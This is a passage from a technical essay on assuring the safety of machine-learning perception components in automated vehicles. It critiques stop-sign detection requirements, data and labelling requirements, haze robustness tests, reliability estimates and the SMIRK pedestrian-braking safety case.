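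At 30 frames a second, even 1 percent means a false detection about every three seconds, or 1,080 false frames an hour. If these frames are scattered, the car can ignore them by waiting for several detections in a row. But a red advertising board looks like a stop sign for as long as it is in view. If each board causes false detections for four seconds, 1,080 false frames make nine phantom stop signs an hour. As with lane detection, the error rate per frame is of little use without a limit on how long errors last.

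SR3 limits the position error to 1.2 metres because a sign may apply only to a side road or an exit. Whether that is close enough depends on how far apart the roads are, and Hawkins gives no calculation for the figure. The detector cannot meet the limit by itself. It reports a box in the image, and other software works out where the sign is on the road, so the 1.2 metres has to cover that software's error too.

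### One score for three limits

MLR1 replaces the three limits with a single number. A detector gives each box a confidence score, and the car's software ignores boxes that score below a chosen threshold. Lowering the threshold usually raises recall and reduces precision. Average precision (AP) summarises this trade-off as the area under the curve of precision against recall:

AP = ∫ precision(*r*) d*r*, for recall *r* from 0 to 1.

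A perfect detector has an AP of 1. Mean average precision (mAP) is the mean of the AP values for all classes of object, and some versions also average over several IoU thresholds. MLR1 applies only to stop signs. This restriction is important because a detector with an AP of zero for stop signs and 0.93 for 42 other classes would still have an mAP of 0.908 over all 43.

Even for stop signs alone, a detector can pass MLR1 and break each of the original limits. For recall, a detector that finds the sign in 91 percent of frames and never makes a false detection has an AP of 0.91. But it misses the sign in 9 percent of frames, and SR1 allows only 5 percent.

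A detector can report many false signs without lowering its AP. Suppose it finds all 1,000 signs in a test set with confidence above 0.6, and also reports 500 false signs with confidence 0.5. Its AP is 1, because every real sign has a higher confidence than every false one. But if the car accepts any detection above 0.4, it will respond to all 500 false signs. The team could solve this by raising the threshold to 0.55, but they are not obliged to, because MLR1 does not set a threshold.

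Position affects the score only through IoU, the overlap between the detector's box and the true one, and Hawkins does not state which IoU counts as a correct detection. If the threshold were 0.5, a correctly centred box that was 29 percent too small in width and height would just pass. A car that estimates distance from the sign's apparent size would then place the sign 41 percent too far away, at 57 metres instead of 40. Keeping this error within 1.2 metres for a sign at 80 metres would require an IoU of about 0.97.

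IoU is too lenient about distance, but it is stricter than necessary about sideways position. If a sign is 75 cm wide and the detector places it one metre too far to the left, the position is within the 1.2 metres that SR3 allows. But the two boxes do not overlap, so the IoU is zero and the detection counts as wrong.

To validate MLR1, Hawkins asks the team to show that an IoU that violates the mAP also violates SR3. This would show that every detector that meets SR3 also meets MLR1, but safety depends on the converse, that every detector that meets MLR1 also meets SR3. For the 75 cm sign, the check fails even as stated, because a harmless sideways error violates the IoU limit.

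Paterson and colleagues write that a single value is rarely enough to define a safe level of performance. They recommend validating ML requirements through expert review and by simulating a system that meets them. A useful simulation would give the car a detector that only just reaches 0.90 and place its errors where they do the most harm. In this case, the simulation would soon show the car missing signs.

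The simplest remedy is to set separate limits for missed signs, false detections and position, and to use mAP only for comparing models during development. Separate measures also help developers choose the final model. Hawkins recommends a Pareto optimal model, meaning that no other candidate has fewer missed signs without more false detections, or the reverse. Such models can't be identified from a single mAP figure for each candidate, but they can be identified from a plot of missed signs against false detections, which Paterson and colleagues use. Several candidates may be Pareto optimal, so someone must still decide how many unnecessary stops to accept to avoid one missed sign.

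### The listed weather and lighting ranges

MLR2 extends the target to six features of the operating conditions, much as partial operational domains did for lane detection:

| Feature | Levels |
|---|---|
| Rain | None, low, medium, high |
| Fog | None, low, medium, high |
| Glare angle | None, 0, 30, 60 |
| Ambient light | Normal, bright, dark |
| Share of the sign hidden | None, 10 percent, 50 percent |
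| Damage to the sign | None, minor, severe |

A list like this gives the people collecting images something definite to work from. But it doesn't define "high" fog by visibility in metres, so one team may photograph mist while another waits for fog that hides the next junction. Hawkins calls the list simplified, and it leaves out snow and dirt on the lens.

Using the same target for every road also ignores road and traffic conditions. Shahbeigi and Hawkins point out that missing a speed-limit sign is less dangerous on an empty highway than on a busy one.

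Like the failure budget for lane detection, MLR2 does not specify whether its limit applies to each condition or to the average across conditions. A detector that finds 99 percent of signs in three of the four fog levels but only 63 percent in the fourth still averages 90 percent if each level has the same number of images.

Some combinations make the original requirement impossible to meet. If fog limits visibility to 50 metres, no amount of training will enable a camera system to find a sign at 80 metres. The data team cannot solve this by collecting more images of thick fog. The vehicle's designers have to ensure that the car slows down or stops operating.

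### German images for British roads

Hawkins derives five data requirements (DR1 to DR5) from the two ML requirements and groups them under four properties:

- Relevance is how well the data represent the operating environment and the system that will use the component. Images must be sufficiently representative of those from the car's camera (DR1), and all the signs in them must be signs found on UK roads (DR2).
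- Accuracy concerns how errors and variations in collecting, preparing and labelling the data affect the model. Every box must contain the whole sign, even if something hides part of it (DR3).
- Balance is the number of examples of each class. Each sign in the British traffic-sign regulations must have the same number (DR4).
- Completeness is how well the data cover the conditions in the robustness requirement. There must be examples of every viable combination of the listed features (DR5).

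The team in the example uses about 52,000 images from German roads, with 43 classes of sign. To satisfy DR2, it removes images containing signs that do not apply in the UK. This removes misleading examples, but it does not add the missing British signs or account for differences in the signs' surroundings. Germans drive on the right, so most roadside signs in their images are on the right, whereas in Britain they are usually on the left. A model may have learned to rely on signs being on one side, just as the bear detector learned to rely on snow. Mirroring the images would move the signs but also reverse their lettering.

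DR2 does not prevent this because it covers only the signs. An image of a British-looking stop sign on a German street meets the requirement. A better requirement would cover the whole scene, including the side of the road, nearby signs and typical backgrounds.

The camera is another weak point. The German images come from a different camera model, which Hawkins accepts because its performance is comparable and its resolution is identical. His explanation of DR1 also mentions the camera's position on the vehicle, but the check doesn't cover that. Cameras with the same resolution can also show a sign at different sizes, depending on the lens. In an image 1,920 pixels wide, a 75 cm sign at 80 metres is about 16 pixels wide through a lens with a 60-degree field of view but only about 8 pixels wide through a 100-degree lens, which leaves the detector about a quarter as many pixels of the sign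 to work with.

The starting weights come from an autonomous truck. Developers often take a network trained for a similar task and train it further on their own data, which is called transfer learning and saves a lot of computing. Hawkins argues that the scenes are similar enough for this not to compromise safety. They may be, but a truck's camera usually sits higher than a car's, and the network may have learned behaviours from the earlier training that nobody on the new team knows about. Good tests from the car's position would catch many of these, but tests on more German images from the same source would not, because those images share the gaps in the training data.

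### How the images fall short of the list

DR5 requires far more data than the example has. The six features have 4 × 4 × 4 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 1,728 combinations of levels. If the 52,000 images were spread evenly over 43 classes, each class would have about 1,200, which is too few for even one image per combination. A useful estimate needs many more than one, and with 100 per combination the team would need 172,800 images of stop signs alone.

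The word "viable" lets the team drop combinations that cannot occur. The team needs a written reason for each omission, since a combination may be missing only because it is hard to photograph. Paterson and colleagues acknowledge that completeness is difficult in an open environment, where the number of combinations becomes very large.

When the team in the example counts its images, it finds too few with heavy rain. It fills the gap with synthetic images, using simple mathematical models for fog and generative AI for glare and rain, and people check a random sample. Synthetic rain can be a good way to train a model on rare weather, but the team also uses altered images in its final tests when real ones are unavailable. If the same software produced the rain in both sets, a model could do well on the tests by learning how that software draws rain. Hawkins requires different people to create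 the test set, but they would also need rain images from a different source, preferably including some taken on real roads.

The balance requirement, DR4, is for equal numbers of each sign. Images of certain wildlife warning signs are rare, so the team merges them into a single class, and it discards some of the plentiful speed-limit signs. Merging the wildlife signs probably does not harm stop-sign detection, but it means that DR4 is not met either, and that the team has changed the requirement to fit the data.

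### Labels that change between sessions

People draw most of the boxes by hand, and DR3 leaves them too much freedom because it requires the box to contain the entire sign but sets no maximum size. A box around the whole image would satisfy it. More realistically, a box that is 20 percent too wide and 20 percent too high has an IoU of only 0.69 with a tight one. If a branch hides half the sign, a box around the visible half has an IoU of 0.5 with a box around the whole sign. Differences in labelling alone can therefore decide whether a correct detection passes.

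Deciding what belongs in a class is even harder. In *Structured Labeling for Facilitating Concept Evolution in Machine Learning*, Kulesza, Amershi and colleagues (2014) studied how people's idea of a category changes while they label examples, which they call concept evolution. Amershi's slides *Better Machine Learning Through Data* (2016) report a study in which nine machine-learning experts labelled the same 200 web pages twice, four weeks apart. On average, 81.7 percent of their second labels matched their first, and the labels of six of the nine changed significantly. Each expert's labels were compared with their own earlier ones, so differences in skill between experts cannot explain the result.

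Nine people and 200 web pages are a small basis for a claim about road signs. Signs have a standard shape and colour, so an ordinary stop sign should cause much less disagreement. The result is more relevant to unusual cases, such as a severely damaged sign, one held by a road worker, or a picture of one on the back of a van. In later work on language, *Consistency is Key* (2025) similarly reports that people gave inconsistent answers around 25 percent of the time across four labelling tasks.

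Inconsistent labels teach the model conflicting rules and limit what a team can learn from a test. If 5 percent of the frames in a test set have wrong labels, a detector that is always right will score only 95 percent. The team could not use that set to tell this detector from one that misses signs.

The BSI example relies on training the staff and checking random samples of their work, which helps if people misunderstand a clear rule. But *Revolt* (Chang, Amershi and Kamar, 2017) argues that incomplete or ambiguous guidelines lead people to interpret a concept differently, and that screening workers or detecting poor work does not solve this. For example, two careful people can disagree about a road worker's sign because nobody has told them whether it counts.

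Structured labelling lets people record such cases. Within each category, such as "cat" or "not cat", they can form and name groups such as "lions" or "cat posters", and later move, merge or split them. One version also recommends a group and shows similar items. Amershi reports that people revised their labels significantly more often and labelled more consistently with structured labelling than with the usual method of putting each item directly into a category, and that they preferred it. More revisions are a good sign here, because people could see their earlier decisions and correct them.

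*FARPLS* (2024) provides similar evidence from a different task, in which people compared pairs of robot movements and chose the one they preferred. Average consistency was 0.79 for those using a basic tool and 0.89 for those using one designed to help them. That tool differs from structured labelling, so the study supports the general value of labelling aids more than any particular design.

Consistent labels can still be wrong. If every labeller marks hand-held stop signs as "not a stop sign", the labels agree perfectly, but the car may fail to stop at roadworks. The groups make such errors easier to catch, because a safety engineer can review a group called "held by a road worker" without looking at every image. They also help when the definition changes. *Provenance Guided Incremental Learning Under Evolving Concept Definitions* (2026) proposes finding the examples that a new definition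 affects, relabelling them automatically where the new rule gives a clear answer, and asking people about a selection of the ambiguous ones. With a group for hand-held signs, the team could update all of them at once and spend its time on images where a hand is barely visible.

### Why test data need a different mix

Balanced training data stop a model from neglecting rare signs. For the final tests, Hawkins wants extra images from the extremes of the listed ranges. Hawkins also wants combinations of conditions that are hard for human drivers or earlier systems, such as a partly hidden sign in fog and low light. Paterson and colleagues write that verification data must be accurate and relevant but need not be balanced or complete, and that testers should choose them with an adversarial mindset. A test set with the same mix as the training data would contain few of these difficult cases.

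Such a test is good at finding weaknesses but cannot directly give a failure rate for the road. Suppose a detector misses the sign in 20 percent of foggy frames and 2 percent of the rest. If half the test frames are foggy, it misses 11 percent and fails the 5 percent limit. If fog makes up 1 percent of frames on the road, the rate there is

0.01 × 0.20 + 0.99 × 0.02 ≈ 0.022,

or 2.2 percent, which passes. The team needs this second number to compare the detector with a limit on all driving, but should also report the 20 percent, because the average hides it.

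The number of empty frames has an even greater effect on precision. Suppose a detector finds the stop sign in 95 percent of frames that contain one and reports a false sign in 1 percent of frames that don't. In a balanced test with 1,000 frames of each kind, it makes 950 correct detections and 10 false ones, for a precision of 99 percent. On a drive where only 1,000 of 100,000 frames contain a stop sign, it makes 950 correct detections and 990 false ones, and its precision falls to 49 percent because there are 99 times as many empty frames as in the test.

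Paterson and colleagues allow test data to be incomplete, but gaps in the data limit what the team can claim. If the test set has no heavy rain in the dark, the team cannot use the results to show that the model meets MLR2 in those conditions. The team should either test that combination or exclude it from the claim and tell the vehicle's designers.

### What the haze test obliges the team to report

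Fog is especially difficult for the camera in the example, so the team adds increasing amounts of artificial haze to the images. Hawkins uses DeepCert, a method for checking how image classifiers respond to such changes, and reports that the chosen model keeps an mAP of 0.90 up to a haze level of 0.5. Paterson and colleagues call their version of the graph an illustrative example, so 0.5 should not be taken as a measurement of a real product.

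DeepCert can also prove that haze below a certain level will not change the class the model gives to any image in the test set. The proof applies only to those images and to the mathematical model of haze it uses. It doesn't cover the position of the boxes, and Paterson and colleagues recommend a separate method for that.

The stated aim of the test is to show that the detector finds stop signs in fog at least as well as a competent human driver. A graph of mAP against haze cannot show this without results from people looking at the same scenes. Paterson and colleagues offer another criterion, under which the robustness requirement is met if a haze level of 0.5 is above the level expected in normal operation. Applying it requires knowing how much fog on a real road corresponds to a haze level of 0.5.

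A rough conversion is possible if 0.5 means that half the contrast is gone. In uniform fog, contrast falls exponentially with distance, and meteorologists commonly define visibility as the distance at which 5 percent remains. If *V* is the visibility, the haze level at distance *d* is approximately

haze = 1 − e^(−3*d*/*V*).

For a sign at 80 metres, a haze level of 0.5 corresponds to a visibility of about 350 metres. If visibility is 100 metres, the haze level does not fall to 0.5 until the car is about 23 metres from the sign. With the same reaction time and wet-road braking as before, the car can stop within that distance only if it is travelling at about 42 km/h or less.

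ISO/PAS 8800 requires the team to report this limit to the designers of the encompassing system. Reporting only "robust up to haze 0.5" would give them little they could use. They also need to know what visibility and distance this corresponds to, how uncertain the conversion is, and whether the limit still applies in rain, in darkness or when a sign is partly hidden. Hawkins mentions a limit on fog as one possible outcome of renegotiating the requirements.

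The car also needs a way to recognise that it has reached the limit. In the example, the software that prepares the images may reject those that are too dark or noisy, and a rejection can put the whole car into a safe state. The software could also reject images because of fog. But rejected images never reach the model, so its test results leave them out unless the team counts them separately. A detector could score well in fog because the software had removed all the difficult frames, even though the car would still have to stop for any stop signs in them.

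Finally, the haze limit must be measured on the model that will run in the car. Paterson and colleagues describe a car computer that needs a compressed version, which stores the model's internal numbers less precisely. They repeat the verification on that hardware because performance may fall. If compression reduced the haze limit from 0.5 to 0.4, the highest safe speed at 100 metres' visibility would fall from about 42 to 35 km/h.

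## Arguing from component results back to a safe system

Salay and colleagues point out a gap between two example claims in the safety case templates of Bloomfield and colleagues. The first is that a self-driving vehicle averages at most 89 crashes per million miles, with 95 percent confidence. The second is that its object detector correctly identifies traffic lights in 87 percent of the images that contain them. The templates do not show how the detection rate affects the crash rate. A detection rate of 87 percent might be good enough or far too low, depending on which lights the detector misses and what the car does next.

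Engineers can try to link a component's results to the safety of the system with a statistical estimate, tests of the whole control loop, or a written argument. An estimate gives a probability that holds only if the assumed mix of inputs is right. Closed-loop tests show how the system responds to the component's errors in the situations the testers chose. A written argument can draw on both and reveal which steps neither supports.

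### A fault tree with a learned part

*Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (Dong, Huang and colleagues, 2021) applies the statistical approach to a simulated underwater robot that inspects pipelines and power cables. A trained model recognises objects in the robot's camera images, and the robot must keep a safe distance from them.

Dong and colleagues begin with a hazard and operability study (HAZOP), in which experts go through the data passing between the parts of a system and ask what would happen if a value were wrong, missing or late. For example, a wrong value from the object detector could bring the robot too close to a pipe. They then trace the events that lead from the wrong value to the robot getting too close, and arrange them in a fault tree, with the harm at the top and its possible causes below. An OR gate joins causes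 that are each sufficient, and their probabilities roughly add up when they are small. An AND gate joins causes that have to occur together, and their probabilities multiply if the causes are independent.

The tree also works in the other direction, from a tolerable risk to a requirement on the model. In an invented example, the robot gets too close if its thrusters fail, or if the model misidentifies a pipe and the acoustic guidance also fails. The operator tolerates this in one mission in 10,000. Thruster failures account for five missions in 100,000, and the acoustic guidance fails one time in 100. If *p* is the chance per mission that the model misidentifies a pipe, then

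5 × 10⁻⁵ + *p* × 10⁻² ≤ 10⁻⁴, so *p* ≤ 0.005.

Dong and colleagues do not set a numerical target for their robot. They suggest benchmarking it against human divers and remote operators, but warn that data on how well these people perform may be lacking.

### Estimating how often the model will be wrong

To compare the model with such a target, Dong and colleagues estimate the probability that it misclassifies a random input. They weight each possible input *x* by its probability density in use, Op(*x*), which they call the operational profile:

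λ = ∫ *I*(*x*) Op(*x*) d*x*,

where *I*(*x*) is 1 if the model misclassifies *x* and 0 otherwise. Nobody can evaluate this for every possible image, so they approximate it in four steps:

1. Divide the possible inputs into small cells. Each cell is smaller than the shortest distance between two examples with different labels, so all inputs in a cell should have the same right answer.
2. Estimate from operating data how likely an input from each cell is.
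3. Draw random inputs from each cell and count how many the model gets wrong.
4. Multiply each cell's error rate by its probability, add up the results, and calculate an upper confidence bound.

For images, the number of cells is far too large. Dong and colleagues therefore compress each of the robot's images from 256 × 256 pixels to eight numbers before estimating the operational profile, and they test only a sample of cells.

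They publish exact results for three artificial data sets, in which each input is a point in a square:

| Data set | Error on test data | Estimated λ | Upper bound (97.5 percent confidence) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main example | 0.0180 | 0.0049 | 0.0049 |
| Sparse data | 0.0800 | 0.0083 | 0.0083 |
| Dense data | 0.0079 | 0.0052 | 0.0053 |

If the test data represent real use, the ordinary test error already estimates λ. Yet the test error is higher than the new estimate in every row, and almost ten times as high for the sparse data. Dong and colleagues attribute the low estimates to the robustness of the models. The low estimates could also come from how the method handles cells without labelled data, where it takes the model's most frequent prediction as the right answer. If the model is wrong throughout such a cell, the method counts no errors there. This would explain why the gap is widest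 for sparse data, where more cells are empty, and narrowest for dense data.

The upper bounds also look too tight. For the main example, the paper lists a variance of 0.000004, or a standard deviation of 0.002. With that value, its formula gives a bound of 0.0088, not the published 0.0049. The published figure is correct only if 0.000004 is the standard deviation.

Dong and colleagues list seven assumptions and discuss how each could fail. To handle empty cells, they assume that the model does better than random guessing in every cell, which they concede is a strong assumption. They also assume that the data match the conditions of use, but developers often break this match by deliberately balancing their training data. A third assumption is that the estimates for different cells are independent. The definition of λ also assumes that successive inputs are independent, so an engineer who converts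 λ into failures per hour for a video camera faces the same correlation problem as in lane detection.

For the underwater robot and a wheeled robot that recognises traffic signs, the paper graphs the estimates but gives no system target to compare them with. The estimates cover only classification. The underwater robot can also come too close to a pipe because the detector reports the pipe in the wrong place or too late. Those errors would need their own branches of the tree and their own estimates.

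### The limit on test hours

A simpler approach is to operate the system and count failures. If dangerous failures occur at a constant rate of λ per hour, the probability of seeing none in *T* hours is e^(−λ*T*). To claim with 95 percent confidence that the rate is below a limit, a team needs enough failure-free hours to bring this probability down to 5 percent at the limit:

*T* = ln(20) / λ ≈ 3 / λ.

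For a limit of 10⁻⁸ per hour, that is about 3 × 10⁸ hours, or 34,000 years of continuous driving. A fleet of 10,000 cars, each driving an hour a day, would need 82 years. A single failure would raise the total to about 4.7 × 10⁸ hours. The hours count only if the test conditions match those of later use and the system stays the same.

A fault tree can reduce the testing needed to support a very low failure rate, but only if the components fail independently. Suppose the detector fails dangerously once in 10,000 hours and a backup fails to cope in one of 10,000 such cases. If these failures are independent, the combined rate is 10⁻⁸ per hour. Testing the detector takes about 30,000 failure-free hours, and testing the backup takes about 30,000 cases in which it has to act. Showing by test alone that they do not fail together more than once in 10⁸ hours would still take 3 × 10⁸ hours. The claim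 of independence therefore has to come from an analysis of the design, and a mistake in that analysis can change the combined rate by much more than the statistical uncertainty in either test.

Simulation can provide test hours faster than road driving. Those hours help show that the system is safe only to the extent that dangerous situations arise as often in the simulator as in reality and the model makes the same errors on simulated images as on real ones.

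### Testing the model inside the control loop

Many component errors do no harm. A car that can stop within 50 metres can miss a pedestrian at 80 metres and still stop in time, as long as it detects her soon enough to begin braking at 50. A test on stored images counts that miss like any other. In a control-loop test, the model's output changes what the car does and therefore what its camera sees next, so the test shows whether the car stops.

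The difficulty is the number of possible situations. *Compositional Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems with Machine Learning Components* (2017), by Tommaso Dreossi, Alexandre Donzé and Sanjit Seshia, takes falsification, the search for a case in which the system breaks a stated requirement, and divides it into two parts. The first part tests the rest of the system with two imaginary classifiers, one always right and the other always wrong. If the system is safe with both in a given situation, the classifier does not matter there. If it is safe only with the one that is always right, a wrong classification could cause a failure. The second part looks for images from those situations that the real classifier gets wrong, and checks them in a full simulation. Dreossi, Donzé and Seshia demonstrated the method on a simulated emergency braking system.

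This saves effort because the search can skip errors on pedestrians who are already safe. A crash found this way proves that the simulated system breaks its requirement. If the search finds no crash, the system may be safe, or the search may have missed the dangerous images.

Verification aims to cover every case. In *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems* (2023), Corina Păsăreanu and colleagues study an aircraft that uses a camera to taxi along a centre line. A neural network estimates the aircraft's heading and sideways distance from the line, and a controller uses these estimates to steer. The researchers replace the camera and network with a table that gives the probability of each estimate for each true position, based on the network's results on test images. A program can then examine the simplified system exhaustively and calculate the probability that the aircraft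 leaves the taxiway.

That probability is exact for the table, but the table treats successive errors at a given position as independent. Errors that persist, such as those caused by worn paint, can therefore carry the aircraft much farther than calculated.

In *Assumption Generation for Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* (2023), Păsăreanu and colleagues leave the network out altogether. They calculate the weakest condition on its outputs under which the controller keeps the aircraft safe. The argument is then of the assume-guarantee type:

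- If the network's outputs satisfy condition *A*, the aircraft stays on the taxiway.
- The network's outputs satisfy condition *A*.
- Therefore the aircraft stays on the taxiway.

A program can prove the conditional claim for a simplified model of the aircraft. The claim about the network remains empirical, because no program can check it for every image a camera might take. Still, the developers gain a precise requirement that they know to be sufficient, which the lane-detection case lacked. The perception contracts used in lane keeping are conditions of this kind. During operation, engineers can also monitor the parts of the condition that concern outputs the software can observe.

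### When the learned component controls everything

The more of a system's work a learned component does, the closer its safety requirements are to the system's. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues, 2025) adapts AMLAS to reinforcement learning, in which a controller learns by trial and error from a reward. The example is a simulated delivery vehicle that has to reach a goal before its energy runs out, spend no more than 20 time steps in unsafe zones, and avoid an obstacle. Because the learned controller commands both wheels, its safety requirements are the same as the system's, word for word.

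Testing complete missions then checks the system requirements directly, so nobody has to convert a crash rate into a recall figure. The example's targets are lenient. Imrie and colleagues require the vehicle to reach its goal in at least 60 percent of missions, and seem to allow a collision in up to 10 percent. (They write that the vehicle will not collide "with probability of 0.1", which could also mean that it only has to avoid a collision in one mission in ten.) Twenty-nine random missions without a collision are enough to support a 10 percent limit with 95 percent confidence.

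With a car's limit of 10⁻⁸ per hour, the same approach requires the hundreds of millions of hours of testing calculated above. A controller without separate parts also produces no intermediate results to reason from, so a team that cannot test for long enough has little other evidence to use. Imrie and colleagues note that the overlap with the system requirements is smaller if the learned component controls only the steering.

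### SMIRK, from the requirement to the results

In *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*, Borg, Henriksson and colleagues (2022) publish a complete safety case for the ML component of SMIRK, a pedestrian emergency braking system, along with its code and data. SMIRK runs only in a simulator, and they stress that nobody should ever use it in a real vehicle. Its ODD is deliberately limited to a rural single-lane road in clear daylight, with a top speed of 70 km/h, no other traffic, and at most one pedestrian.

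Radar detects objects and calculates the time to collision. When that falls below four seconds, a trained detector looks for a pedestrian in the camera image. A "safety cage" then uses a second trained model to check whether the object resembles the training images, and the car brakes only if it does. The cage is meant to prevent "ghost braking", which is braking for something that is not a pedestrian.

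The system requirement is to brake if and only if a collision with a pedestrian is imminent. Borg and colleagues divide it into a requirement to identify pedestrians and a requirement to reject objects unlike those in the training data, and then set numerical limits. They adapt most of these from the earlier study of pedestrian crossings by Gauerhof and colleagues, and take the 93 percent below from an example in AMLAS. Engineers from a company that had not developed the model tested it on 208,884 new images:

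| Measure | Written limit | Model alone | Model with safety cage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrians identified within 80 m | At least 93 percent | 96.1 percent | 94.4 percent |
| Pedestrians missed within 50 m | At most 7 percent | 0.18 percent | 3.2 percent |
| False detections per image within 80 m | At most 0.1 percent | 0.21 percent | 0.015 percent |
| Sequences of five images with two or more misses within 80 m | At most 1 percent | 0.13 percent | 2.3 percent |

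Borg and colleagues conclude that the model with its cage meets every requirement. In the last row, however, they compare the result with a limit of 3 percent, although the requirement that 99 percent of sequences pass allows only 1 percent to fail. Under the written limits, the model alone makes too many false detections, and the model with the cage misses pedestrians in too many sequences.

#### The road worker

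The cage raises the number of misses within 50 metres from 165 to 2,927. Results for separate groups show whom it affects. The final test images contain three simulated people in almost equal numbers:

| Person | Missed by the model alone | Missed with the safety cage |
|---|---|---|
| Male road worker | 54 | 2,600 |
| Woman in business clothes | 74 | 87 |
| Child | 4,126 | 4,329 |

These include misses at all distances, and most of those for the child are beyond 80 metres, where the requirements don't apply. The safety case identifies children as the most troublesome group and shows that they meet the limits. But 92 percent of the misses that the cage adds are of the road worker, and all the added misses are within 50 metres. If the three people are as evenly represented at that range as they are overall, he appears in roughly 29,000 images there, and the cage makes SMIRK miss him in almost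 9 percent of them. That exceeds the 7 percent limit, although the average across all three people is 3.2 percent.

The training images showed two men and a woman in casual or business clothes, so the cage probably rejects the worker because of his clothes. SMIRK also keeps rejecting any object that the cage has rejected once. A single rejected image could therefore stop the car from braking for him at all.

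SMIRK also performs poorly on people who are only partly in the picture as they enter or leave the camera's view. With the cage, it misses them in 226 of 1,031 images, or 22 percent.

#### The simulated drives

Borg and colleagues also tested the complete system in 25 scenarios with a pedestrian. SMIRK passed all 25 because it began braking as soon as the radar reported a time to collision below four seconds. It still hit the pedestrian in two scenarios. The requirement is to begin braking, and it allows for unavoidable collisions.

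In one of the two collisions, the pedestrian starts 15 metres ahead, and the car slows from 11 m/s to about 3 m/s before it hits her. In the other, a woman runs towards the car from 20 metres away, and the car starts at 16.00 m/s and hits her at 15.99 m/s. Even moderate braking at 5 m/s² from the start of the scenario would have slowed the car by about 6 m/s, so the short distance cannot explain why it barely slowed. Either the radar reported her late or the brakes took effect late. The test measures SMIRK's delay from the radar's first report to the start of braking, so it would not show either delay.

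This is the only scenario with a pedestrian coming straight towards the car. Borg and colleagues chose the 25 scenarios from 2,430 combinations and write that they cover every pair of conditions. But the six appearances and five walking directions alone make 30 pairs, and 25 scenarios can cover at most 25 of them. No scenario has a child or a road worker coming straight towards the car. The road worker appears in four scenarios, and SMIRK brakes in all of them, so the system tests don't reveal the problem seen in the image tests.

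Even if the 25 scenarios had been random samples of driving, passing all 25 would rule out only failure rates above about 11 percent, with 95 percent confidence.

The ghost-braking tests are the weakest part of the evidence. The objects that SMIRK has to ignore are spheres, cubes, cones and pyramids. The simulated countryside contains only what someone puts there, and little changes except the clouds. Borg and colleagues acknowledge that this limits what the negative examples can show. They also gave all pedestrians one radar signature and all the shapes another, much simpler one, and they accept that more realistic signatures might have changed the results. SMIRK's safety case therefore supports a claim about a simulated car on a nearly empty simulated road. Its great strength is that all the data are public, so outsiders can find problems such as the missing pairs and the road worker.

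### The missing link in SMIRK's argument

Bloomfield and colleagues want every step of an argument to have a side claim explaining why the lower claims are enough to support the upper one, though they admit that authors often omit side claims for conciseness. The safety argument for SMIRK needs one to explain why identifying 93 percent of pedestrians within 80 metres is enough for a system that must brake whenever a collision is imminent. Borg and colleagues support the figure with a feasibility study and the simulated drives, but they don't derive it from a tolerable rate of collisions.

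The safety case template by Salay and colleagues, called ISCaP, supplies this kind of link. Its top claim is an upper limit on the probability that a perception error leads to a crash. The limit for each claim follows mathematically from the limits for the claims below it. Only the lowest claims depend on generalising from test results, which is uncertain. The template divides the top claim by situation, error pattern and perception conditions, as in the stopped-car example, until the measurements it needs are ones that developers can make on images.

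For SMIRK, this approach would start from the braking distance. At 70 km/h, a time to collision of four seconds corresponds to 78 metres. With half a second of reaction time and braking at 5 m/s², the car needs about 47 metres to stop. It can therefore fail to detect a stationary pedestrian for about 1.5 seconds, or 15 images, before a collision becomes unavoidable, so the harmful pattern is a run of more than 15 misses. An isolated miss is harmless, but a rejection by the safety cage is harmful because it lasts until the car reaches the pedestrian. Defining this pattern first would have shown a team that one rejection matters more than dozens of scattered misses.

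ISCaP has the opposite weakness from SMIRK's safety case. Salay and colleagues leave evidence about the component itself, such as whether its data are adequate, to a separate argument they do not specify. They also assume the rest of the system works as designed. If a radar fault caused the late braking in SMIRK's near-full-speed collision, the argument would not cover it. If the radar was designed to report that late, the definition of the harmful pattern would have to include the delay. The sum over error patterns is an upper limit only if the list includes every pattern that matters.

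The two approaches would work well together. ISCaP could be used to derive the limits that SMIRK borrows, and SMIRK's records show how much evidence is needed to support the lowest-level claims, even on an almost empty road.

### What to do about a shortfall

When a component fails to support the system claim, the team has five honest responses.

Retraining suits errors that cluster in a condition missing from the training data, if the camera images contain enough information to avoid them. The road worker is such a case, since the model alone already finds him and the cage needs to learn that he is a person. Imrie and colleagues describe how a team can return to the data stage after a failed verification. But retraining can fix one weakness and create another. Dong and colleagues trained the sign detector of their wheeled robot to resist small changes to its images, and its mean average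 precision fell from 0.98 to about 0.81. They warn that a drop this large can make the model less reliable overall. The team therefore has to repeat all the tests after retraining, with a new road worker case, because the old one is now in the training data.

Narrowing the ODD makes sense if the system can easily recognise the difficult condition in time and respond safely. For example, a car can measure fog and slow down. Excluding road workers from SMIRK's ODD would improve the figures without making the car safer, because workers appear without notice and the car would have to recognise them to switch itself off.

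A monitor is appropriate where a simpler measurement can reveal the error and reacting to a false alarm does little harm. Monitoring the battery temperature in an electric car meets both conditions. SMIRK's cage meets neither, because it is a trained model and it reacts to an unfamiliar object by not braking. Within 80 metres, it removed 307 false detections and added 2,762 misses, or about nine misses for each false detection removed. Whether that is a good trade depends on how dangerous each error is. The hazard analysis rates a missed pedestrian as more severe, but ghost braking as harder for the driver to control.

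The system's engineers can move the requirement to another part if that part measures the relevant quantity more directly. SMIRK's radar already detects objects on a collision course. If the car braked for every such object, it would no longer depend on the camera to recognise a road worker. Salay and Czarnecki describe this stricter obstacle requirement, which works best at low speed because it causes needless braking.

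Refusing deployment is right when severe harm is possible and no feasible evidence could show that the remaining risk is tolerable. One sign is that each round of retraining fixes one group of errors and exposes another, which suggests that the team is still learning from the tests what the requirement should have included. Other signs are that nobody can describe the conditions in which the errors occur, or that the claim could only be supported by more hours of test driving than anyone will do. A team can refuse one use and still permit another. For example, a detector that isn't good enough to control a car's brakes could help sort recorded images for human reviewers.

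Relaxing the limit after seeing the result, as in the lane-detection case, is legitimate only if the new limit rests on a new calculation that someone who did not know the result would accept.

### Whether a component can have a safety case

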